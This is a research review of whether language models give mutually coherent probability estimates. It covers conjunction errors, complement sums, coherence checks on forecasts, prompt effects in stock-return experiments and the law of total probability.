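GPT-5 was much more coherent than the people, but it made an error on nearly one conjunction in five. Its errors were mostly small, and the count includes any excess, even a single percentage point. The rates were also low in 100 further sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, so knowledge of the 2020 result does not explain them. In those sessions, 12.9% of conjunctions and 14.7% of disjunctions broke the rules.

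The almost perfect score on complements is less impressive because GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. Each session kept the seven most recent questions and answers in view, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 was asked for Joe Biden's chance of winning Ohio, it could see the chance it had already given Trump and subtract that from 100. The conjunctions were a harder test because, from the fourteenth question onwards, GPT-5 could no longer see any of its answers about single states.

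Some of the conjunctions also left little room for error. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 92% chance of winning Montana and 55% of winning Georgia, so the probability that he wins both must lie between 47% and 55%. If the two results tend to go together, the right answer is near the top of that range, and an estimate only a few points too high counts as a fallacy.

Sessions with more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 among the people. Imannezhad and colleagues connect this to an early "quantum" model of human judgement, which uses mathematics from quantum physics. In that model, the order in which someone considers two events can change the answer, and a conjunction can be judged more probable than one of its parts but never more probable than both.

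Arithmetic could also explain the correlation. If GPT-5's answers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), then whenever P(A and B) is two points above P(A), P(A or B) must be two points below P(B), so the two errors occur together. The study also used two sets of three states, and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates. This would produce some correlation even if the two kinds of error were unrelated within a session.

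### Sums that miss 100

If GPT-5's complements were coherent partly because it could see its earlier answers, models should do worse when they answer each question separately. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models about 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for a final exam. Separate questions asked for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not. The average sum ranged from 92.3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, it was 110.0. The model and the questions differ from those in the election study, so separate questioning may not be the only reason GPT-5.4 was less coherent than GPT-5.

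In a control test, the scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, and every model's answers for the two outcomes summed to 100. The models can therefore apply the rule for complements when the prompt supplies a number, but their own estimates for the two outcomes don't sum to 100.

Cho and Koshiyama add a model's answers for success and failure, and call a sum above 100 optimism and a sum below 100 pessimism. The sum alone can't show either one, because it would be the same if the two answers were swapped. A model that exaggerates the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions also gets a sum above 100. GPT-5.4-mini fits that description, with average answers of about 57 for success and 56 for failure.

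The Bayesian Sampler's pull towards the middle cannot produce these sums either, because it leaves the probabilities of an event and its complement adding up to 100. Some of the bias comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this training and found that the average sum rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models. For example, it rose from 93.6 to 118.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and fell from 116.1 to 99.9 for Qwen3-14B.

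The same benchmark found few conjunction errors. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made none. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 5%, and Mistral Large had a rate of 10%. These percentages come from only ten sets of events, so one or two answers could change them noticeably.

The five models did much worse on a test of *monotonicity*, which presented evidence at four levels of strength. The probability should rise steadily as supporting evidence gets stronger and fall steadily as opposing evidence gets stronger. In English, the models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. Random answers would move the wrong way about half the time.

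Unlike the conjunction fallacy, these reversals do not violate any axiom of probability. A forecaster who thought a start-up was likelier to succeed if its founder had five years of experience rather than ten would be coherent, though probably wrong about start-ups. Most such reversals are poor judgements about the world, or variation between runs when the levels of evidence are close. They can still do harm, for instance when someone uses a model to rank two plans and it puts the weaker one first.

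### A model built to output probabilities

Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities that automated systems can act on directly. TypeSafe calls these answers typed decisions. General-purpose models, by contrast, learn mainly to write text. Jev is the main subject of the audit by Li and colleagues, who compared it with Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026.

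Li and colleagues tested models on 160 texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked a multiple-choice question about all three. Jev's probabilities that a label did and did not apply should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. This error was about half that of Qwen's stated probabilities and less than a quarter of that of Qwen's token probabilities. Variation between Jev's repeated answers would account for only about 0.013. Most of the error occurred where Jev was unsure. The average error was 0.142 when Jev gave the label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

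The audit also tested nested events, where one event implies another and so can't be more likely than it. The probability that one of two labels applies must be at least as high as the probability of either label alone. Likewise, the probability that a label does not apply must be at least as high as the probability of any other label. Jev broke these rules by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, compared with 14.5% for Qwen's token probabilities.

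Jev's errors were larger when a rule involved three labels. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 texts. It also gave "either of these two labels" a probability 0.137 lower than the sum of its probabilities for the two labels.

These errors resemble the pull towards the middle in the Bayesian Sampler. Since exactly one of three labels applies, coherent answers must average 0.333 for a single label and 0.667 for a pair. Jev's averages were 0.380 and 0.624. The formula 0.72θ + 0.14, which has the same form as the one above, gives 0.38 and 0.62. It also gives the total of 1.14, because each of the three single-label answers is about 0.047 too high.

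The formula fails when the question contains the word "not". "The label is not X" describes the same event as "the label is one of the other two", but Jev's average for it was 0.674 instead of 0.62, so the wording also affected Jev's answers. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels erred in the opposite direction, summing to 0.71 on average, so not every model's probabilities are pulled towards one half.

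A developer who checks only a label and its negation could easily miss the problem, because the small excess for a single label is added to the total only once. When a system asks about three labels separately and treats the answers as a distribution, the excess is added three times. Switching to multiple choice guarantees that the probabilities sum to 1, but it also changes them. Jev's yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average.

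### Could models have memorised the Linda problem?

The Linda problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and web pages, which are the kind of text that models learn from. A model could therefore give the right answer by recognising the problem. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), for example, Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original version of the task but wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version, and its average probability for the correct answer fell from about 90% to under 3%.

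Memorisation would explain the contrast, but so might some other effect of the edit. The 500 responses also provide less evidence than responses to 500 different problems would, because they repeat one problem in two answer orders and Jev gives nearly the same answer each time.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They added to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. The description already gave the answer, but o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, chose the bank teller and explained the conjunction fallacy, even though neither option was a conjunction.

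Malek and colleagues made similar edits to 97 well-known puzzles, so that each became trivial. The share of correct answers fell from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3, a later OpenAI model. For 64 of the puzzles, they also rewrote the trivial version with a new setting and the same logic. All nine models tested did better on these rewritten versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzles, which suggests that the resemblance was misleading them. The rewriting method probably exaggerates this gain, because they used o1 and a Gemini model to write the new versions and discarded any that the model that wrote them then answered wrongly.

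A correct answer to the Linda problem is therefore very weak evidence that a model is coherent. The low rates of conjunction errors in the two 2026 studies are better evidence, because pairs of American states do not resemble the Linda problem and the models gave a number for each event instead of choosing between two statements. The rule that a conjunction cannot be likelier than its parts is also widely known, but it helps only when a model has the probabilities of the parts to compare. GPT-5 usually could not see those probabilities, yet it kept about four in five conjunctions within the limits set by the parts. In that setting, conjunction errors were less frequent and much smaller than in people, but they still occurred.

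## Do forecasts stay coherent when several events are linked?

Plans often depend on the probability that several real events happen together, or that one happens if another does. In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues applied their ten checks to questions about such probabilities and compared each model's coherence with its accuracy. The models they tested are now out of date, but later studies have reused the checks and questions.

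The test needed events that happened after the models' training data ended but whose outcomes were already known. It used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets that were settled between May and mid-August 2024. It also used questions based on news articles. The answer to these is usually "yes", because articles mostly report things that happened, so a language model also wrote variations. For example, a question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to similar ones about Pakistan, Turkey and Iran. The test used 1,000 of these news questions.

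They kept only the most relevant of 2,000 possible combinations of events, but some pairs were still only loosely related. One question, from a companion set about events up to 2028, is whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion if the Democrats win the House of Representatives. Treating these two events as independent would be coherent and probably close to the truth, so passing a check on such a pair is no evidence that a model can judge strong dependence.

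The study tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most models answered both with and without written reasoning. Each version answered 500 sets of questions per check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check. A set of answers failed if a bettor could use it to guarantee a profit of at least 0.01.

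| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% |

These are sizeable contradictions. In the earlier conditional-question example, the forecaster's other answers implied a joint probability of 0.15. The forecaster would fail the conditional check, Cond, only by giving a joint probability of about 0.23 or more, or one too low by a similar margin.

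However, the o1-mini results do not show that linking events caused the problem. The model failed more than half of the paraphrase checks, which involve only the same event described in different words. Every check on linked events combines several answers, so answers this unstable would fail many of them anyway.

The GPT-4o-mini results are better evidence that linked events are harder. On the news questions, the model failed 27% of paraphrase checks but 88% of conditional checks. GPT-4o, tested on the questions about events up to 2028, failed 37% of paraphrase checks and 66% of conditional checks. Errors have more chances to add up in a conditional check, which uses three answers, than in a paraphrase check, which uses two. But GPT-4o still failed 60% of conditional checks when Paleka and colleagues scaled the profit by the number of questions.

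### Are incoherent forecasters less accurate?

If incoherent forecasters were reliably less accurate, a coherence test could identify forecasts for 2028 or 2050 that are likely to be inaccurate before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between each forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

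| Check | Metaculus and Manifold questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best. The negation check predicted it poorly on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate. The study lists 15 forecasters, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately, and leaves out any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. The reversal on the news questions may be due to chance, because with 14 forecasters and no real relationship, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.36 would turn up about one time in five.

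Paleka and colleagues warn that so few forecasters may not represent future ones, and that better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional check had a much stronger correlation than the exam, but it was the best of ten checks on the first set of questions and close to the best on the second, and singling it out after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. All ten checks combined had only a slightly stronger correlation than the exam. With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

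Making a forecaster more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate, even when coherence and accuracy are correlated across forecasters. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to satisfy particular coherence checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

Training a model to be more accurate has had an uneven effect on its coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. The training made the model more accurate and, on questions about events up to 2028, reduced its average arbitrage profit by 15%. The profit fell on nine of the ten checks but rose by 46% on the negation check. The frequentist measure fell by only 4% overall.

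Better calibration may not make forecasts more coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged. The models they tested also gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

### GPT-5.1 with web search

Newer models that can search current news still give contradictory forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. The model could search the web for articles published before each question's release. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, and GPT-5.1 answered every question separately.

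Some questions formed a *partition*, a set of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1. The squared difference between the sum and 1 averaged 0.047 for an event and its negation and 0.224 for partitions, which correspond to gaps of about 0.22 and 0.47. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so many of the gaps were probably smaller. GPT-5.1 also sometimes rated one event as more likely than a second event that must happen if the first does.

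Yuan and colleagues then averaged ten runs of each question, which cut the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for partitions. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten removes 90% of the squared error due to random variation and none of the rest. On that assumption, random variation accounted for about 85% of the squared error on negations but less than a quarter on partitions. Part of that variation may come from the searches, which can find different articles each time.

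The remaining error on partitions is a persistent bias, and the probabilities probably summed to more than 1. In another comparison, Yuan and colleagues lowered every probability by the same proportion, and the partition error fell by 20%. The error would have risen if most of the sums had been below 1.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, offer one explanation for sums above 1. They suggest that when a model has little information about a claim, merely including the claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. A model that has no information about an actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, measuring its confidence in each of ten candidate answers separately. Its total confidence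 in the ten was often above 1, and was higher on average for the questions it got wrong.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin add that this behaviour may not be strictly irrational, because someone's decision to ask about 1980 is weak evidence for 1980. The two sessions then have different information, so their answers need not fit one distribution. That defence is weaker for a forecasting system whose questions come from a fixed list covering every outcome, because being asked about an outcome is then no evidence for it.

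### Fifteen models and 14 questions about a share

Andrews and Sarkar compared many more recent models on a narrower task. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 *stock-days*. In each prompt, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and asked for the probability of one of the 14 events described earlier, such as a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations on the next trading day.

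The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, of which rounding could explain at most 0.00005. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, almost a hundred times as high. Because the arbitrage profit also measures how far a set of answers is from being coherent, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have had to move by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make them coherent.

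The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. Comparing this range with the range of arbitrage profits exaggerates the difference, because an arbitrage profit can fall to zero and a Brier score cannot fall far on questions like these. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still average about 0.205 on the 14 questions, because the outcomes are uncertain. Being wrong by 0.10 on every question would add only 0.01. Comparing the models in pairs is fairer. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. Coherence therefore separated the models more reliably than accuracy did on the same data.

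The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. We would expect some agreement because the true probabilities are coherent. If no coherent forecast comes within 0.20 of all a model's answers, at least one of those answers must be 0.20 or more from the truth. A low arbitrage profit does not guarantee accuracy, since forecasts can be coherent but wrong, as Ben's were. The accuracy ranking is also less reliable because several of the models had training data from after the trading days in the test and may have learned some of the outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B could not have, because OpenAI released it before the first of those days.

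Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B for forecasts that nobody can score yet, about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day. The longer horizon may not be the cause, because these prompts also told the model to assume the company would still be listed.

### Joint events across shares and days

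The 14 questions all concern one share on one day. To test linked events, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two shares and asked the 14 questions about each. They also asked for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of ranges, such as a large fall in both. Pooling the separate questions about the two shares automatically raises the bettor's profit, because the bettor can exploit whichever share has the worse contradiction. Adding the joint questions raised the profit by a further 0.0024, more than the bettor's average profit against the model in the standard test.

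Joint questions about the same share on several days also raised the profit. Results for different numbers of days are harder to compare, because the number of days to forecast was in the prompt and affected the answers. The model's next-day forecasts were more coherent when that number was three than when it was two.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions to rule out the effect of asking more questions. Every set had four questions about the range of share A's return and four joint questions about both shares. In a *linked* set, the joint questions combined one range for share A with each of the four ranges for share B, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range for share A. In a *dispersed* set, each joint question used a different range for share A. Its probability could not exceed the probability of that range, but the joint probabilities did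 not have to sum to a particular total.

The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.0021. The joint answers themselves were no worse in the linked sets, because the linked sets for a given share together contain the same 16 joint questions as the dispersed sets, and each question went to a separate session. The linked sets revealed errors that the dispersed sets did not. A user who asks about only a few loosely connected events may therefore see no contradiction, even if the probabilities would not fit together in a larger plan.

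### How the prompt changes coherence

In another series of experiments, Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 next-day questions and changed how they asked them.

| Change from the standard prompt | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add counts of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Add the company's name | Slightly higher |
| Add the company's name and a news headline | Much higher |
| Add instructions to count past returns in each range and then use judgement | Much higher |
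| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for at least six of seven remarks |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two events with little logical connection together | Higher |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

A headline may improve the forecast for each event taken alone and still make the 14 forecasts less coherent, because a separate session decides how far to shift each probability and nothing forces those decisions to agree. This matters because people usually assume that more information improves a forecast. Disagreement between sessions could also explain why supplying the counts helped and telling the model to do the counting hurt. When the prompt includes the counts, every session starts from the same numbers. When it gives instructions instead, each session has to count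 60 returns and then make its own adjustment. The experiments did not test either explanation.

Irrelevant remarks raised the profit as much as tenfold. The largest increases came when the user reported "feeling really optimistic about this" or wrote that their "gut says the probability is around 70%". A small shift towards the user's number would be enough to cause an increase of that size. If every answer moved one-twentieth of the way towards 0.70, the probabilities of the four return ranges would sum to 1.09. A bettor could then sell a quarter of a ticket on each range and make about 0.022 per unit staked, roughly ten times the average profit in the standard test. But a remark about having had coffee that morning, which contains no number, also raised the profit.

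Averaging helped little here because GPT-OSS-120B's answers rarely changed between runs. It helped GPT-5.1 much more on negations, where most of the error was random. A developer can check whether a model's errors are mostly random by running the same questions several times before paying for repeated runs on every forecast.

All the prompt experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which received about 95% of the study's 365,100 queries. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. A less coherent model might react differently to a headline or a remark, and the ranking of the 15 models could change under another prompt. The study covers only share returns sorted into numerical ranges, so the effects may be larger or smaller for elections, wars or medical treatments.

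### Asking every question at once

GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly coherent probabilities when one prompt listed all 14 events, and the remaining incoherence was about the size that rounding would produce. In the standard test, the model saw the same 60 returns in every session but gave only one probability per session, and those probabilities were not consistent with a single distribution.

The 14 questions are an easy case for this method because once a model has chosen probabilities for the four return ranges, it can get all the other answers by addition. GPT-5 had a similar advantage on complements in the election study, where it could see its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether one prompt would work as well for the joint questions about two shares or several days, which require many more probabilities to fit together.

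Someone planning alone can use this result by putting all the related questions in one prompt. It is less useful to an organisation whose staff ask questions separately, or to software that makes a new call for each forecast. In the contradictory set of answers described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B put the probability of a return within one standard deviation of zero at 0.8167. An analyst who asked that question would put the chance of a larger move at about 18%. A colleague who asked separately about the lower and upper halves of that range would get 0.4000 and 0.3833, which imply a chance of about 22%. Each forecast would look reasonable, and neither person could detect the disagreement without seeing the other's answers.

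Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events before answering a single question. Users who ask separate questions could then get answers based on the same underlying distribution, without needing to know which other questions to ask.

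## Do models' overall estimates match the sum of their conditional estimates?

An analyst who wants the probability of a market fall can ask a model for it directly. The analyst can also ask how likely a recession is, and how likely a market fall would be with and without one, and combine the three answers. Both routes should give the same number. The rule that requires this is the *law of total probability*, which applies to any set of cases of which exactly one must be true:

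P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over all the cases z

An event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. In the earlier table, a market fall has a probability of 0.83 with a recession and 0.21 without one. Weighting these by the probabilities of a recession (0.30) and no recession (0.70) gives the 0.40 in the bottom row.

Now suppose a model gives case z a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the only alternative. It gives X a probability of 0.8 if z is true and 0.3 if it is not. The rebuilt probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the model answers 0.70 when asked about X directly, the residual is 0.10 as a plain difference. In *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), it is

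log(0.70/0.30) − log(0.60/0.40) = 0.847 − 0.405 ≈ 0.44

Log-odds avoid the problem with plain differences described earlier. A move from 0.50 to 0.40 is a change of 0.41 in log-odds, while a move from 0.99 to 0.89 is a change of 2.50.

The residual does not show which answer is wrong. The 0.6 for z could be wrong, since changing it to 0.8 would make the direct answer of 0.70 consistent with the two conditional probabilities. The error could equally be in the conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, or in the direct answer.

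Paleka and colleagues' ExpEvidence check applies the two-case version of this law to forecasts of real events. A single real event has an outcome but no known true probability, so such a test can't easily show whether the model's overall estimate or the one calculated from its conditional estimates was closer on a particular question.

### Questions with exact answers

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on invented situations whose true probabilities can be calculated. Scientist AI, a proposed system whose training would penalise contradictions of this kind, prompted the work. Each item gives the model a short set of records and concerns a *latent variable*, a fact that the records bear on but do not state. The items fall into four families.

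| Family | Records given to the model | Latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim from one to three sources, with each source's past accuracy | Whether one source is careful or careless |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a machine, with how often each of three faults causes each symptom | Which fault is present |
| Causal | Counts of outcomes with and without a treatment, split by a factor that affects both | That factor |
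| HoVer | Reports on the parts of a claim, from sources of varying reliability | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

In one source item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful papers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Given all the records, the true probability that one paper, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The *Gazette* reports that the plant will stay open, so closure is less likely if the paper is careful (0.114) than if it is careless (0.374). Weighting these two figures by the probability of each case gives an overall probability of closure of 0.307.

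A model gets five separate calls about this item: one for closure, two for the *Gazette* being careful or careless, and one for closure under each of those two assumptions. With three possible faults, it gets seven. The model cannot see its answers from other calls. For the conditional questions, it is told to suppose that a completely reliable check has established the case. Answering under this hypothetical differs from revising a forecast after real news.

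The HoVer items come from a published collection of claims that take several facts to verify. A language model split each claim into independent parts and replaced the real names with invented ones, so the tested models could not answer from memory. The whole claim is true only if every part is true, so its probability is the joint probability of the parts.

The causal items involve a slightly different question. In one, technicians charged 500 batteries either slowly or quickly, and used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer and better production line. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept their capacity, but that figure exaggerates the benefit of slow charging. To find the chance that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly, the model has to weight the two lines' success rates under slow charging, 20.4% and 78.1%, by each line's share of all the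 batteries, 44.2% and 55.8%. The correct probability is 52.6%.

Source, diagnostic and HoVer items also have two versions. The full version gives every number needed for the calculation, and the qualitative version replaces the numbers with words such as "usually". Potash kept only items whose main probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9 and in which the latent variable made a real difference to the target. Otherwise, a model could have looked coherent just because every answer was close to 0 or 1.

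### Separating wording noise from persistent incoherence

A residual can come from unstable answers or from judgements that really conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). If the residuals for one item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and look like noise. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the direct answer is higher than the model's other answers imply in all three wordings.

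With only three wordings, though, noise rarely averages out to exactly zero. Potash therefore treats each residual as a fixed amount for the item plus a random amount for the wording. The variance of the three residuals, averaged over items, estimates the variance of the noise, σ². An average of three such residuals still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, so that amount has to come off:

persistent residual = √( average squared mean residual − σ²/3 )

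If the expression under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

Subtracting the noise makes a large difference for two models with similar noise, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.50) and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 (0.53). It lowers Gemini's persistent residual from about 0.40 to 0.28 and GLM's from about 0.33 to 0.11. Averaging over several wordings should therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave a good part of Gemini's. The uncertainty ranges for the two corrected residuals overlap, so this difference between the models is uncertain.

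### Results for seven models

The average residuals and gaps below come from 90 items. The noise and persistent residuals come from the 57 of those items that Potash asked in three wordings. All residuals are in log-odds.

| Model | Average residual | Average gap in percentage points | Wording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
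| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the test could not tell which of the two was more coherent. Persistent incoherence was statistically detectable in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol. The estimate for Opus was zero, but the true value could be as high as 0.14, so this does not show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's two residuals differ so much because it was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few, and the persistent residual gives large errors extra weight.

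On the source and diagnostic items that stated every number, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055, which is little more than one percentage point for probabilities near 50%. These items are calculations that current models can do, but there were only five per family. The HoVer items also stated every number, yet the average residual on them ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Haiku.

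Six of the seven models had average residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on qualitative diagnostic items, so replacing numbers with words was not the main difficulty either. On qualitative HoVer items, Gemini's average residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Models seem to have the most trouble when the evidence is vague and the claim has several linked parts.

The direction of the errors differed between models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its rebuilt ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Haiku's pattern would be expected if it overestimated conjunctions, since the HoVer claims are conjunctions. Even within one model, most of the incoherence varied from item to item, so a developer could not remove it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

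The two most coherent models also wrote the least reasoning. That comparison mixes models from different companies, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. Neither comparison shows what happens when a user gives one model a larger reasoning budget. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, tested this by having GPT-6.1 Sol estimate neighbourhood populations. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high made its repeated answers agree more closely, but the typical gap between its estimate for a whole area and the sum of its estimates for the parts rose from 12.0% to 13.4%.

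### Does a large residual mean a wrong answer?

Potash could compare every direct answer with the truth. Within each model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic, as it did for the arbitrage profit. If the direct answer is 0.70 and the rebuilt one is 0.60, they are 0.44 apart in log-odds, so they can't both be within 0.22 of the truth. In general, the residual can't exceed the sum of the two routes' errors, so if it is large, at least one route must be badly wrong. Both routes can still be badly wrong when the residual is small, because they can share an error.

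Some of the correlation may also reflect the mix of items. The average error of the models' direct answers was 0.09 on items that stated every number and 0.69 on qualitative items, where residuals were usually larger too. Even a measure that only separated easy items from hard ones would therefore have correlated with error. Part of the measured error on qualitative items comes from differences in how words are interpreted, since the "true" answer depends on the hidden number Potash used for a word like "usually".

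The samples are also small. The correlations use 130 comparisons per model, two from each HoVer item. Only two of GPT-6.1 Sol's residuals and four of Opus's were above 0.5, so there is almost no evidence about what a large residual means for the most coherent models.

Rebuilding the probability from conditional estimates did not generally make it more accurate. The rebuilt probability was closer to the truth than the direct one in 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the residual was above 0.5, the rebuilt probability was closer in 64% of Gemini's 25 comparisons but only 28% of Haiku's 32. The errors in DeepSeek's rebuilt probabilities came mainly from its estimates of how likely each case was.

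On one causal item, DeepSeek's direct answer was wrong, but its conditional estimates combined to give the right one. It gave a probability of 0.6735 that a battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly. That was the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly, so the model had not adjusted for the difference between the production lines. In separate calls, it correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rate on each line, and those answers combine to the true value of 0.605.

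### The macro fallacy

Research on simulated opinion surveys favours combining conditional estimates over asking for the overall estimate directly. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) split a population into two groups, then split each of those in two, and so on, to form a binary tree. They describe each group to the model in words, ask for an estimate, and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole population, weighting each group by its share. The law of total probability requires this figure to be the same at every level of the tree.

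Suppose a model estimates that 70% of adults support a new tax. It then estimates 72% for younger adults and 52% for older ones. If each group makes up half of the population, these estimates imply a total of 62%. When each group is further split into city and country, the model gives 76% and 60% for the younger groups and 50% and 34% for the older ones. If the four groups are equally large, the total is now 55%. At most one of the three totals can be right, and the estimates alone don't show which.

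Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations across several kinds of problem and a range of leading models. They looked most closely at *persona prompting*, in which the model answers as a described kind of person. Population estimates built from the model's answers for smaller groups often matched human data better than its direct estimates for the whole population. They call this pattern the *macro fallacy*. It persisted when they changed the structure of the tree and the quantity being estimated. In their view, the models contain relevant information about particular groups but do not reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

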